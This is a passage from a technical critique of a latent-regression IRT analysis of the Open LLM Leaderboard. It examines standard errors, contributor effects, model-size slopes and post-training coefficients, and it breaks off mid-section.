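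3. Treat the current capabilities as known, calculate which way each coefficient should move to raise the likelihood, and move it part of the way.
4. Return to the second step, with smaller and smaller moves in the third.

If $\psi_t$ stands for all the coefficients in round $t$, the third step is

$$\psi_{t+1} = \psi_t + g_t\, H_t^{-1} s_t$$

where $s_t$ is the gradient of the log-likelihood, $H_t$ measures its curvature, and $g_t$ is the step size. Each gradient is noisy because it depends on random draws. As $g_t$ falls towards zero, roughly like $1/t$, these errors average out and the coefficients settle down.

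According to Chalmers's *Mixed effects modeling for MIRT models* (2024), the manual page for the mirt function that does this, about 20 to 50 per cent of the proposals should be accepted. The function discards the first 200 rounds if the model has random effects, such as those for contributors. Hardy and colleagues allow up to 5,000 rounds.

### Five hundred samples of items

As in their comparison of the six structures, Hardy and colleagues fit the latent regression to a small random set of items from each benchmark, and they repeat this 500 times. They combine the results with an inverse-variance average. If sample $b$ gives a slope $\hat\beta_b$ with standard error $\mathrm{SE}_b$, the combined slope is

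$$\bar\beta = \frac{\sum_b w_b\, \hat\beta_b}{\sum_b w_b}, \qquad w_b = \frac{1}{\mathrm{SE}_b^2}$$

More precise estimates get more weight. Suppose one sample gives a slope of 0.40 with a standard error of 0.10, and another gives 1.00 with a standard error of 0.30. The weights are 100 and 11, and the combined slope is 0.46, compared with a simple average of 0.70. If a fit doesn't produce a usable standard error, its estimate gets half the weight of the least precise valid one. This happened for fewer than 0.5 per cent of the estimates.

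The weighting limits the effect of very poor fits on the average, but it biases the average towards shallow slopes if samples with steep slopes also tend to have large standard errors. A simple check would be to compare the average with the median of the 500 estimates.

The arbitrary sign of each factor may also cause problems, because a fit that reverses a factor also reverses its slope. If a quarter of the fits reversed a factor with a slope of 0.40, the average slope would fall to 0.20. Starting each fit from positive loadings usually prevents this, but a factor with weak loadings might still be reversed. Hardy and colleagues describe no step that aligns the signs before averaging, so the signs of the loadings are worth checking, especially for the four factors with reliabilities below 0.30.

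### The standard error of the average

Hardy and colleagues calculate the standard error of the combined slope as

$$\mathrm{SE}(\bar\beta) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_b w_b}}$$

With equal weights, this divides the standard error of a single fit by $\sqrt{500}$, or about 22. They justify the formula by noting that each sample draws its items independently. However, all 500 fits use the same language models. If the large models on the leaderboard happen to be unusually good for their size, every fit will overestimate the slope, and averaging the fits won't remove that error.

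We can estimate the size of the problem with the standard error formula given earlier. Suppose there are 4,281 independent language models with a variance of 0.25 in log size, a residual variance of 1 in capability, and an error variance of 2.45 from the small number of items, which corresponds to a reliability of 0.29.

| Source of uncertainty | One fit | Average of 500 fits |
|---|---|---|
| Which language models are in the data | 0.031 | 0.031 |
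| Noise from the sampled items | 0.048 | 0.002 |
| Both together | 0.057 | 0.031 |
| Formula in Hardy and colleagues | 0.057 | 0.003 |

The correct standard error is about twelve times the one from the formula. The true gap is probably wider, because the language models on the leaderboard are not independent.

Because the item draws are independent, the spread of the 500 estimates shows how much their average would change if someone drew 500 new samples of items and used the same language models. To find out how much the slope depends on the language models, an analyst would have to resample those as well. It would be best to draw whole families at a time, so that all the descendants of a base model enter or leave together. This would take many more fits, but even 50 such samples would give a useful estimate.

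Resampling also provides little evidence about what the slope would be on a newly written test of the same skill, because it only draws items that the benchmarks already contain. Each sample draws five items per benchmark, so 500 samples make 2,500 draws from IFEval's 531 items. Each item appears almost five times on average, which makes the samples very informative about these existing items.

### Contributors and related language models

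The contributor effect is included to account for pseudo-replication among related language models. If a shared effect gives $m$ language models a correlation of $r$, they provide about as much information on their average capability as $m/(1 + (m-1)r)$ independent models.

Hardy and colleagues group the submissions into 878 contributor categories, with about five language models in each. They report that contributors account for 3.0 per cent of the variance in latent capability after controlling for size and post-training. With $r = 0.03$, five language models from one contributor provide as much information as 4.5 independent ones, so the correction is small for most contributors. It is large for a contributor with 100 submissions, which provide only as much information as about 25 independent ones.

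But contributors don't correspond to base models. Hundreds of accounts may fine-tune the same 7-billion-parameter base, and one account may fine-tune several bases. Suppose 100 accounts each submit one fine-tune of the same base, and the results have a correlation of 0.50. Together they carry about as much information as two independent language models, but the contributor effect treats them as 100. This matters especially for the slope on size, because they all have the same size. Hardy and colleagues note that the method allows further random effects, for example for architecture. An effect for the base model seems more important than one for the contributor, and the leaderboard's metadata include a column for the base model.

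The equation also assumes that contributor effects are unrelated to size. This is doubtful, because groups with more money can build larger language models and also train them better. The estimated slope then mixes the slope among language models from the same contributor with the slope between contributors. If the first is 0.8 and the second is 1.4, the estimate falls between them. Adding each contributor's average log size to the regression would separate the two. The slope within contributors is usually closer to the effect of size alone, although it is more sensitive to errors in the recorded sizes.

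### The units of a latent slope

A latent capability has no natural unit, so the software has to set one. Phil Chalmers, mirt's developer, told Ezanloo (2018) in *latent regression model in mirt* that the program sets the latent variable's variance term to 1 and its intercept to 0. In the manual, capability is the sum of fixed effects, random effects and a residual, so the variance set to 1 must be the residual's. If the slope on size is 0.5, a tenfold increase in size therefore raises capability by half the standard deviation found among language models with the same size, post-training and contributor effect.

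An example in *Mixed effects modeling for MIRT models* supports this reading. It simulates three groups with average abilities of 0, 1 and 2 and a within-group standard deviation of 1, and presents latent regression as a way to recover the differences of 1 and 2. If the program instead set the total variance to 1, the differences would be about 0.77 and 1.55.

Because slopes are reported in units of the residual standard deviation, adding explanatory variables changes the reported slopes. Suppose a capability is scaled to have a total variance of 1, its slope on log size is 0.50 on that scale, and log size has a standard deviation of 0.5. With size alone in the regression, the residual standard deviation is 0.97 and the reported slope is 0.52. If post-training labels that are unrelated to size are added and explain another 30 per cent of the variance, the residual standard deviation falls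 to 0.80. The reported slope then rises to 0.63, although the effect of size has not changed.

A slope can therefore grow after we add controls even if the controls removed no confounding. To compare slopes across two regressions, we can first divide each by the total standard deviation of the capability, which includes the part that the regression explains. Within a single regression, the ratio $\gamma/\beta$ doesn't depend on the capability's unit, so we can still express tuning as an equivalent increase in size.

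A slope of 0.5 on the general factor and a slope of 0.5 on the mathematics factor don't necessarily add the same number of points to a benchmark score. Each slope is measured relative to the residual spread of its own factor, and the benchmark's items may depend much more on one factor than on the other.

### What independence between the factors now means

In the bifactor model without a regression, all seven capabilities are uncorrelated across the whole collection. In the latent regression, only the residuals are uncorrelated. The capabilities themselves can be correlated because they depend on the same variables. Through size alone, the covariance between the general factor and specific factor $k$ is

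$$\mathrm{Cov}(\theta_0, \theta_k) = \beta_0\, \beta_k\, \mathrm{Var}(x)$$

If two capability factors have slopes of 1.0 and 0.5 on log model size, and log size has a variance of 0.25, the factors have a covariance of 0.125 and a correlation of about 0.11. The model must allow the factors to correlate, because otherwise size could not raise both.

This changes how we should read a specific slope. The general factor now describes which language models do better on all the benchmarks than others with the same size and post-training. Suppose that, among such models, a one-unit increase in the general factor raises the log-odds of success on an MMLU-Pro item by 1. If a tenfold increase in size raises the general factor by 1 unit and the log-odds by 1.3, the general factor accounts for 1.0 of the increase, and the remaining 0.3 must come from the MMLU-Pro factor. If the item's specific loading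 is 1.5, that factor's slope on size is 0.3/1.5 = 0.2.

The result depends on the assumption that the residuals are uncorrelated. Suppose the true MMLU-Pro factor has a residual correlation of 0.1 with the general factor. The regression sets this correlation to zero, so it attributes the shared part to the general factor and subtracts about $0.1\beta_0$ from the specific slope. If the general slope $\beta_0$ is 1, a true specific slope of 0.10 would appear as zero. A small specific slope, positive or negative, may therefore reflect only how the bifactor model divides the capabilities, though this is less likely for a large one.

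### The printed code and the equations

The code that Hardy and colleagues print for the latent regression mostly matches their equations, but the contributor term differs. Both include model type, chat template, mixture-of-experts status and log size, and both give every factor its own set of coefficients.

The mirt function has two inputs for random effects. According to *Mixed effects modeling for MIRT models*, the input called `random` adds effects to the item intercepts, while `lr.random` adds them to the latent capabilities. The equations put the contributor effect on the capabilities, but the printed code uses `random`. The two versions of the log-odds for item $j$ of benchmark $k$ are

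$$\text{equations:}\quad a_{j0}(\theta^*_{i0} + u_{c0}) + a_{jk}(\theta^*_{ik} + u_{ck}) - b_j$$

$$\text{printed code:}\quad a_{j0}\,\theta^*_{i0} + a_{jk}\,\theta^*_{ik} + \delta_c - b_j$$

where $\theta^*$ is the capability without the contributor effect. In the equations, each contributor has seven effects, and an item responds to them according to its loadings. In the code, each contributor has a single number $\delta_c$ that makes every item easier or harder by the same amount. The two approaches can be equivalent in simpler models where all loadings are equal, but not in this one.

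Suppose a contributor's tuning method improves instruction following and harms performance on MuSR. The equations can represent this with a positive effect on one factor and a negative effect on the other, but the code has only a single number for each contributor, so the pattern stays in the residuals. The regression then treats all of that contributor's submissions as independent evidence about tuning, and the standard errors for the specific factors are too small. The general slope should be less affected, because $\delta_c$ can absorb much of a contributor's overall advantage.

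The printed code also gives contributors different intercepts but the same slope. Hardy and colleagues write an equation with a separate slope on model size for each contributor, and one of their two definitions of slope reliability uses the variance of those slopes. The printed code could support only the other definition, which uses the variance of the slope across samples of items.

Besides the problem with the general factor's range mentioned earlier, the function that assigns items to factors joins its text strings incorrectly. It repeats the general factor's definition before each benchmark's definition, on the same line, whereas the examples in the mirt manual give each factor its own line. The listing is therefore probably not the exact code that produced the results, and the contributor term may also be an error only in the printed version. The paper refers readers to an online repository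 for the rest of its code. Anyone who wants to rely on the standard errors should check there whether the regression used `random` and, if so, rerun it with `lr.random`.

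## What the regression finds about model size

In Hardy and colleagues' latent regression, a tenfold increase in parameters raises the general factor by 1.05 units and the factor specific to MMLU-Pro by 0.52 units, but hardly changes the other five. One unit is the standard deviation among models with the same size, post-training labels and contributor. An average model with 70 billion parameters would therefore be higher on the general factor than about 85 per cent of 7-billion-parameter models with the same labels.

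The first two columns of numbers in the table come from Hardy and colleagues. Their slope reliability is $R = \beta^2/(\beta^2 + \sigma^2)$, where $\beta$ is the slope and $\sigma^2$ is its variance across random samples of items. The next column gives the standard deviation, which is therefore $\sigma = |\beta|\sqrt{(1-R)/R}$. The last column gives a model's chance of getting an item right after a tenfold increase in size, if the chance was 40 per cent before the increase and the item has a loading of 1 on both of its factors.

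| Factor | Size slope | Slope reliability (item samples) | Standard deviation of slope | Chance of success, from 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 1.05 | 0.97 | 0.18 | 66% (general factor only) |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 76% |
| MATH Level 5 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 68% |
| GPQA | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 67% |
| MuSR | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 66% |
| BBH | −0.05 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 64% |
| IFEval | −0.08 | 0.39 | 0.10 | 64% |

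A stable slope can have low reliability if it is small. A slope of exactly zero would have a reliability of zero however precisely we knew it. The IFEval slope varies less from sample to sample than any other, including the general factor's, and its reliability is low only because the slope is so small.

The MMLU-Pro slope varies the most. If the slopes follow a normal distribution, about one in eight samples of items would give a negative slope even without estimation error. MMLU-Pro covers many academic subjects and each sample contains only five of its items, so the factor may represent something different in each sample.

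### How size raises a benchmark score

Hardy and colleagues describe scaling as a "vector of slopes", which means that each capability has its own slope. An item depends on two of these capabilities. For item $j$ of benchmark $k$, a tenfold increase in size changes the log-odds of success by

$$a_{j0}\,\beta_0 + a_{jk}\,\beta_k$$

where $a_{j0}$ and $a_{jk}$ are the item's general and specific loadings. For the BBH item in the table, the change is 1.05 − 0.05 = 1.00. The model becomes much better at the item although the BBH factor itself goes down slightly, because the general factor more than makes up for it. An IFEval item would become harder for larger models only if its specific loading were more than 13 times its general loading.

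The slopes don't support Hardy and colleagues' conclusion that larger models bring diminishing returns on the complex reasoning in GPQA and BBH. A specific slope near zero only means that size helps with a benchmark about as much as we would expect from its effect on the general factor. In the example, the chance of solving the BBH item still rises from 40 to 64 per cent.

The signs of the five small slopes also mean little, because the regression ignores any residual correlation with the general factor, and a correlation of only 0.1 would shift a specific slope by about 0.1. Such a correlation is much less likely to explain the MMLU-Pro slope of 0.52. It would have to be about −0.44 to produce that estimate from a true slope of zero, and capabilities usually correlate positively. A positive correlation would make 0.52 an underestimate.

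Hardy and colleagues write that MuSR has a small but significant negative relationship with size, but their coefficient table lists a slope of +0.04. The written claim may refer to the plotted scores, where the fitted line does not hold post-training constant. Models evaluated with a chat template score 1.03 units lower on the MuSR factor, so if their share rose by 10 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size, the plotted slope would be about 0.04 − 0.10 = −0.06. Either way, the effect of size on the MuSR factor is close to zero.

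### Size and the observed scores

Hardy and colleagues also analysed the leaderboard's observed scores using generalizability theory, which divides the variance of the scores among several sources. Here the sources are the benchmark, the contributor, the architecture (such as a particular generation of Llama) and the deployment type, which combines the post-training label with details such as the chat template and numerical precision. The method also estimates interactions between sources. For example, contributor and benchmark interact if one contributor's models do unusually well on mathematics.

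They first fitted this model without size and then added it:

$$s_i = \mu + \beta x_i + \sum_S (u_S + v_S\, x_i) + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of one model on one benchmark and $x_i$ is its log size. Each source $S$ can change the level of the scores through $u_S$ and their slope on size through $v_S$. The table groups the interactions by whether they involve the benchmark.

| Source | Share of variance, size left out | Share of variance, size included | Share of the variance in slopes |
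|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 43% | 46% | 30% |
| Contributor | 9% | 8% | 17% |
| Architecture | 4% | 6% | 13% |
| Deployment type | 2% | 1% | 3% |
| Interactions with the benchmark | 15% | 17% | 23% |
| Other interactions | 13% | 10% | 14% |
| Residual | 15% | 11% | – |

The benchmark accounts for a large share of the variance mostly because benchmarks differ in difficulty. Hard benchmarks lower every model's score, which doesn't affect the ranking. If we leave this part out, contributors account for about 15 per cent of the remaining variance.

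Contributors had a larger share than architectures in every version of the analysis, whether Hardy and colleagues used broad or narrow categories. But the difference is uncertain, because the 90 per cent intervals in their Bayesian version overlap, at 4 to 13 per cent for contributors and 2 to 9 per cent for architectures. The analysis also has no term for the individual model, so if an account submitted a single excellent model, the results don't show whether the account's methods are good or only that model is.

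In the latent regression, contributors account for just 3 per cent of the variance in latent capability. Their 9 per cent share is of all the variance in scores, including differences in benchmark difficulty, so it would be wrong to attribute the 6-point gap to size and post-training. In the observed scores, adding model size to the regression reduces the contributors' share only from 8.6 to 7.8 per cent.

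The variance components imply an average slope of about 11 leaderboard points per tenfold increase in model size. The slope's standard deviation across benchmarks, contributors, architectures and deployment types is about 10 points. If the slopes are normally distributed, roughly one combination of these factors in seven would have a negative slope.

Part of this variation arises because the same gain in capability adds different numbers of points to different benchmarks, as shown earlier. The benchmarks' slopes would therefore differ even if size had the same effect on every capability.

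Benchmark floors can also create apparent differences between contributors. In the fitted model, the standard deviation between contributors is about 2 points at 1 billion parameters and 8 points at 70 billion. Hardy and colleagues infer that the gap between contributors widens with size, but very small models score close to the guessing rate whoever trained them, which leaves little room for differences. Their model also assumes that a contributor's level at 1 billion parameters is uncorrelated with its slope, so above that size it can represent a gap that widens or stays constant, but not one that narrows.

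The same choice of starting point affects the claim that about 40 per cent of all variation is linked to size. Suppose a contributor's slope is 5 points steeper than average. At the average log size, which is about 0.8 (6 or 7 billion parameters) based on the paper's figures, its models score 4 points higher. The calculation counts these points as linked to size, although they are a difference in level between contributors. If we measure log size from its average instead, the size-linked share calculated from the same variance components is about 18 per cent.

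Hardy and colleagues calculate that the common slope alone explains 13.5 per cent of the variance in scores, or 26 per cent when variance from benchmark difficulty is excluded. The latent regression gives a similar result. Their figures imply a variance of 0.25 in log size, so a slope of 1.05 explains about 22 per cent of the variance in the general factor among models with the same labels and contributor. Ilić and Gignac found 25 per cent on the leaderboard's first version. In all three analyses, parameter count leaves most of the variation between models unexplained.

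### Comparing the slope reliabilities of 0.53 and 0.97

For the observed scores, the squared average slope is 1.12 times the variance of the slopes, so the slope reliability is 1.12/(1.12 + 1) = 0.53. In their abstract, Hardy and colleagues contrast this with the 0.97 for the general factor, which they call "highly stable across ecosystem controls". Because the two figures measure stability under different conditions, the contrast is only limited evidence that estimating latent capabilities makes the effect of size much more dependable.

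The reliability of 0.53 measures how much the slope varies between benchmarks, contributors, architectures and deployment types. According to the formula in the appendix, the reliability of 0.97 measures how much it varies between random samples of items. The regression never estimates a separate general-factor slope for each contributor or architecture, so we can't conclude from the 0.97 that the slope is the same for all of them. The paper does warn in a footnote that the two reliabilities are "not directly exchangeable".

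We can make the comparison somewhat fairer by leaving out differences between benchmarks, since the general factor combines all six. The benchmark and its interactions account for 53 per cent of the variance in slopes. Without them, the reliability becomes

$$\frac{1.12}{1.12 + 0.47} = 0.70$$

This removes more than a third of the gap between 0.53 and 0.97 without using any latent capabilities.

We can also apply to observed scores the test that the general factor passed. Suppose the slopes of individual items average 11 points, with a standard deviation of 10. The slope of the average score on 30 random items would have a standard deviation of $10/\sqrt{30}$, or 1.8 points, across samples of items. Its reliability would be $11^2/(11^2 + 1.8^2) = 0.97$.

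| Slope on size of | Conditions across which the slope varies | Slope reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Observed scores | Benchmarks, contributors, architectures, deployment types | 0.53 |
| Observed scores | Contributors, architectures, deployment types | 0.70 |
| General factor | Samples of items | 0.97 |
| Average score on 30 items (hypothetical) | Samples of items | 0.97 |

The high reliability still shows that the general-factor slope doesn't depend on a lucky choice of questions from these benchmarks. Testing whether the slope is also stable across contributors would require fitting a latent slope that can differ between them. Until then, 0.70 is a better guide than 0.97 to how much the slope might change with a different group of contributors.

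### The plotted curves and the new ranking

Hardy and colleagues plot the capability scores against size and call the curves from the latent regression "denoised". Including size in the model pulls these scores towards the values that size predicts, so the plots exaggerate how closely capability follows size. For the general factor, size would appear to explain 28 per cent of the variance instead of 22.

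The effect is much larger for the less reliable MMLU-Pro factor. With a slope of 0.52, size explains about 6 per cent of the real variance in that factor, but it would seem to explain almost half of the variance in the plotted scores. A reader could easily conclude from the tight cluster of points that size nearly determines what a model knows.

The slopes of the plotted curves are also hard to interpret. Before plotting, Hardy and colleagues passed each score through the normal distribution function, rescaled the results to run from 1 to 100 and took logarithms. The rescaling depends on the best and worst models in the data, so the curves don't show the slopes in the table of coefficients.

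They then ranked the models by their general-factor scores and compared the result with the leaderboard. The two rankings have a Spearman correlation of 0.86 and a Kendall correlation of 0.66, so about 83 per cent of all pairs of models are in the same order in both. About 90 per cent of the models in the leaderboard's top tenth stayed there, but only one of the approximately 43 models in its top 1 per cent did. Of the models in the bottom 1 per cent, 64 per cent stayed there.

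Random noise is unlikely to explain such a large change, although Hardy and colleagues conclude that noise strongly affects the top positions. If the two sets of scores followed a joint normal distribution with the same rank correlation, about 20 of the 43 models would have stayed in the top tenth. Even a completely random ranking would have kept about four there. This suggests that the two rankings systematically measure different things.

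One difference is that the leaderboard average includes benchmark-specific capabilities. A developer who tunes a model to follow instructions unusually well can raise its IFEval score, which makes up a sixth of the average, without changing the general factor much. The model would then place lower in the new ranking than on the leaderboard, even if the scores had no noise.

The general-factor scores also depend partly on model size itself. If a 7-billion- and a 70-billion-parameter model gave exactly the same answers, the larger one would score about 0.15 × 1.05 = 0.16 units higher, assuming a reliability of 0.85. This is sensible for making the best guess of a model's capability from limited evidence, but odd for ranking models on a leaderboard, because a small model that performs unusually well gets a lower score for being small.

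### Knowledge, reasoning and size

Hardy and colleagues interpret the MMLU-Pro slope as evidence that knowledge depends on scale even beyond the general factor. The leaderboard alone doesn't establish this, because MMLU-Pro tests reasoning as well as knowledge, and GPQA, which requires graduate-level science, has a slope of only 0.07. But the GPQA slope isn't strong evidence against the interpretation, because most models score close to the guessing rate on that benchmark.

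Research on the ADeLe test battery by Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) supports the distinction between knowledge and reasoning. It doesn't use factor analysis, so a model's results don't depend on which other models are in the data. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), the earlier version of the paper, used GPT-4o to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on 18 kinds of demand, such as knowledge of natural science or logical reasoning. A model's ability on each scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time.

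Among the 15 language models tested, knowledge was high in very large models and lower in small models and in distilled ones, which learn from a larger model's outputs. But models trained to reason step by step were clearly better at quantitative and logical reasoning, even with only 7 billion parameters. The ratings also showed that MMLU-Pro places a wide range of demands on a model, so its specific factor may not be pure knowledge.

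The ADeLe study also found that abilities barely improved between the two largest models of a family. This is weaker evidence of diminishing returns than it seems, because those models are fairly close in size on a logarithmic scale. The step from 90 to 405 billion parameters in the Llama family is about two-thirds of a tenfold step, and the step from 14 to 32 billion in the distilled Qwen models is about a third.

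Two studies from 2026 tested factual knowledge more directly. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) used 1,400 questions about facts that a model can't work out by reasoning, such as the year an obscure museum opened. Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose by 15.9 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size, and size explained 91 per cent of the variance in accuracy.

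The slope depended heavily on how obscure the facts were. It was 7 points for the easiest of seven groups of questions, 30 for the fourth and 2 for the hardest. Floor and ceiling effects produce this pattern, so the overall slope of 15.9 depends on the mix of easy and hard questions.

Li also examined whether newer models know more than older ones of the same size. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, accuracy at a given size rose by 0.13 points a month, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.04 to 0.33. If knowledge had followed the "Densing Law", a claim that capability per parameter doubles about every 3.5 months, the rise would have been 1.29 points a month. The data rule out progress that fast, but not slower progress. At the upper end of the interval, a year of improvement would raise accuracy as much as making a model 1.8 times larger.

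The 91 per cent probably exaggerates the relationship with size because of how Li chose the factual questions and the models. To sort the questions by difficulty, Li used six models of increasing size, four of them from the Qwen family. Li dropped any question that a smaller model got right and a larger one got wrong, which removed about 15 per cent of the questions. The analysis of 93 models also leaves out some that refused too many questions or that post-training had damaged.

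Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, did not select their questions this way. They asked models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked whether the references existed and were relevant. For 16 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, size explained 79 per cent of the variance in average quality. When they analysed each combination of model and topic separately, size explained 42 per cent and the number of published works on the topic another 18 per cent.

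In the fitted curve, the log-odds of a good reference rose by 1.48 for a tenfold increase in parameters and by 0.46 for a tenfold increase in published works on the topic. A tenfold increase in parameters therefore raised the odds about as much as having $10^{1.48/0.46}$, or roughly 1,600, times as many works. Models with the same parameter count differed by up to 0.23 on a quality scale from 0 to 1, so training also mattered.

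Both studies found that total parameters predict knowledge well in mixture-of-experts models. In Li's data, total parameters explained 67 per cent of the variance among these models, and active parameters explained 41 per cent. For the general factor, these models had a negative coefficient, which suggests that total parameters overstate their effective size. The best measure of size may therefore depend on the capability.

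Neither study removes general capability from its scores, so neither shows that knowledge rises with size beyond the general factor. Li's result on newer models comes closest, because if reasoning improves at a fixed size while knowledge hardly does, knowledge must depend more on size than reasoning does. Together with the ADeLe results, this makes it plausible that the MMLU-Pro slope reflects knowledge, but the value of 0.52 applies only to that benchmark and those models.

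A larger model may also store a fact without being able to recall it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) distinguishes failures to store facts from failures to recall them. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that a model had not stored fell from 85 per cent at 1 billion parameters to 23 per cent at 27 billion, while failures to recall stored facts became more common. The leading models had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts tested but could not directly recall 26 to 34 per cent of them. When the models reasoned before answering, that share fell to 11 or 12 per cent, so some knowledge that seems missing can be recovered without adding parameters.

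## What the regression finds about post-training

In Hardy and colleagues' latent regression, chat models and purely pretrained models of the same size differ little on the general factor, and merged models score higher than both. The chat template has larger effects. Models evaluated with one are much better at following instructions and worse on MuSR's long reasoning problems. These are all differences between groups of models that people chose to build and submit. Comparisons that hold the base model fixed confirm the gain in instruction following but show hardly any loss on MuSR.

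### The missing reference category

The published coefficients for the general factor are −1.05 for chat models, −1.16 for domain-specific fine-tunes, −0.65 for merges, −1.19 for pretrained models and −1.51 for continuously pretrained ones. Each coefficient compares one type with a reference category that the table leaves out, so the negative values don't mean that all five types are below average.

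The reference is presumably one of two model types that the table omits. Hardy and colleagues count seven types elsewhere in the paper, and the five in Hugging Face's documentation all have coefficients, so none of those five can be the reference. The reference is probably a small leftover group, such as models of unknown type, whose models happen to do very well for their size.

We don't need to know the reference to compare two of the listed types, because it cancels:

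$$(\text{chat} - \text{reference}) - (\text{pretrained} - \text{reference}) = \text{chat} - \text{pretrained} = -1.05 + 1.19 = 0.14$$

The table gives the results of this subtraction for every type and factor, so pretrained models are the reference. The template row compares models evaluated with and without a template. The last row adds the chat and template coefficients, since both labels can apply to the same model.

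| | General | IFEval | MATH Level 5 | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | MuSR | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | +0.14 | +0.02 | −0.31 | +0.09 | +0.28 | −0.18 | +0.01 |
| Domain-specific | +0.03 | +0.06 | +0.18 | −0.06 | +0.06 | −0.31 | −0.08 |
| Merge | +0.54 | +0.07 | +0.03 | −0.24 | +0.10 | −0.29 | +0.08 |
| Continuously pretrained | −0.32 | −0.19 | −0.13 | +0.06 | −0.08 | +0.02 | −0.18 |
| Chat template | −0.22 | +1.82 | +0.29 | +0.08 | −0.66 | −1.03 | −0.03 |
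| Chat with template | −0.08 | +1.84 | −0.02 | +0.17 | −0.38 | −1.21 | −0.02 |

In the first row, chat models are hardly better than pretrained ones on the IFEval factor, although instruction tuning is meant to teach that skill. This is probably because developers usually submit instruction-tuned models with a template, so the template's coefficient contains most of the effect of the tuning. Hardy and colleagues label the template variable "IFT", for instruction fine-tuning. The last row therefore describes an ordinary chat model better than the chat row or the template row alone.

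The missing reference also makes some of the slope reliabilities misleading. The pretrained coefficient on the IFEval factor has a reliability of 0.91 across samples of items, and Hardy and colleagues take high values like this as evidence that IFEval and MATH give a clear signal about post-training. But 0.91 is the reliability of the gap between pretrained models and the unlisted group. If pretrained models were the reference, the chat coefficient would be 0.02, and its reliability would almost certainly be close to zero.

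### Post-training in parameters

A tenfold increase in size raises the general factor by 1.05. The chat advantage of 0.14 is therefore equivalent to multiplying the parameter count by

$$10^{0.14/1.05} = 10^{0.13} \approx 1.4$$

On this estimate, a chat model with 7 billion parameters matches a pretrained model with about 9.5 billion. For merges the factor is $10^{0.54/1.05}$, or about 3.3, so a 7-billion-parameter merge matches a pretrained model with 23 billion.

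| Comparison | Difference on general factor | Equivalent change in size |
|---|---|---|
| Merge against pretrained | +0.54 | 3.3 × |
| Merge against chat | +0.40 | 2.4 × |
| Chat against pretrained | +0.14 | 1.4 × |
| Domain-specific against pretrained | +0.03 | 1.1 × |
| Chat with template against pretrained without | −0.08 | 0.8 × |
| Continuously pretrained against pretrained | −0.32 | 0.5 × |

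These factors don't depend on the units of the general factor. Halving the units would double the chat advantage to 0.28 and the size slope to 2.10, leaving their ratio unchanged. An error in the size slope would change the factors, however. If the true slope were 0.8, merging would be worth a factor of 4.7 instead of 3.3. Misreported sizes flatten the slope, so they make post-training look worth more parameters than it is.

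The conversion fails for factors that hardly respond to size. On the IFEval factor, the template's coefficient is 1.82 and the size slope is −0.08, so the formula would make adding a template equivalent to shrinking the model by 23 powers of ten. A comparison on a single item is more sensible, because the item also depends on the general factor. For an IFEval item with loadings of 1 on both factors, the template adds 1.60 to the log-odds of success and a tenfold increase in size adds 0.97, so adding the template is equivalent to making the model about 45 times larger.

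The chat coefficient on the general factor is higher than the pretrained one, but with only five items per benchmark, a different sample of items could easily reverse the order. The published reliabilities imply that, across samples of items, the chat coefficient has a standard deviation of 0.79 and the pretrained coefficient 0.67. The paper doesn't report the correlation between them, but we can work out a range for how often the order would reverse. If they were perfectly correlated, their difference would have a standard deviation of 0.12, and the pretrained coefficient would be higher in about 12 per cent of samples, assuming a normal distribution. If they were uncorrelated, it would be higher in 45 per cent. For merges and pretrained models, the corresponding shares are 11 and 22 per cent.

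### The chat template and the "alignment tax"

Hardy and colleagues suggest that their results may show an alignment tax, which is a loss of capability caused by training a model to be helpful or follow instructions. The template is associated with a gain of 1.82 on the IFEval factor and a loss of 1.03 on the MuSR factor, which they interpret as a possible trade-off between following instructions and flexible, "soft" reasoning.

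The IFEval coefficient is stable across samples of items, with a standard deviation of 0.18. The MuSR coefficient has a standard deviation of 1.09, so about one sample in six would show a gain instead of a loss. Its average over 500 samples is still clearly negative, but several things besides worse reasoning could explain that.

One is the answer format. EleutherAI's evaluation software, which the leaderboard uses, marks some tests by the answer the model writes out. In others, mostly multiple-choice ones, it compares the probabilities the model assigns to the listed options. A chat template leads a tuned model to begin a conversational reply, perhaps with a sentence of explanation, so the probability of a bare option may no longer reflect the answer the model would give.

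The template is associated with gains on both free-text benchmarks, IFEval and MATH, and with losses on two multiple-choice ones, MuSR and GPQA. MMLU-Pro and BBH, which are also multiple-choice, barely change. Answer format could therefore explain the whole pattern only if it affected some multiple-choice tests much more than others. A general loss of reasoning fits the pattern no better, because BBH consists largely of hard reasoning tasks and its factor shows no loss.

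Such a format effect would be differential error, which latent regression can't separate from capability if it affects all MuSR items about equally. The overestimated correlation between MuSR and IFEval items, mentioned earlier, isn't separate evidence for a trade-off, because anything that raises IFEval scores and lowers MuSR scores would produce the same misfit, whether it changes how well a model reasons or how it answers.

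The requirement that the factors be uncorrelated is not a plausible explanation for the MuSR result. As shown earlier, we can move part of the general factor into a specific factor without changing any prediction. Moving an amount $c$ into the MuSR factor would change the template's coefficient to

$$-1.03 + c \times (-0.22)$$

Setting $c = 1$ or $c = -1$ would change the coefficient by only 0.22, and it would reach zero only at $c = -4.7$. The small slopes on model size were much more sensitive to the choice of $c$, because size affects the general factor much more than the template does.

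A direct test would be to run the same tuned models on MuSR with and without the template, and then again with free-text answers. If the loss appeared only when the software compared option probabilities under a template, it would come from the format. The case for an alignment tax would be much stronger if the tuned models scored below their own bases in all three versions.

### Confounding and selection

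The regression compares models that differ in much more than their post-training, above all in their base model. If $q$ is how good a base model is for its size, the estimated effect of tuning is roughly

$$\gamma + (\bar q_{\text{tuned}} - \bar q_{\text{untuned}})$$

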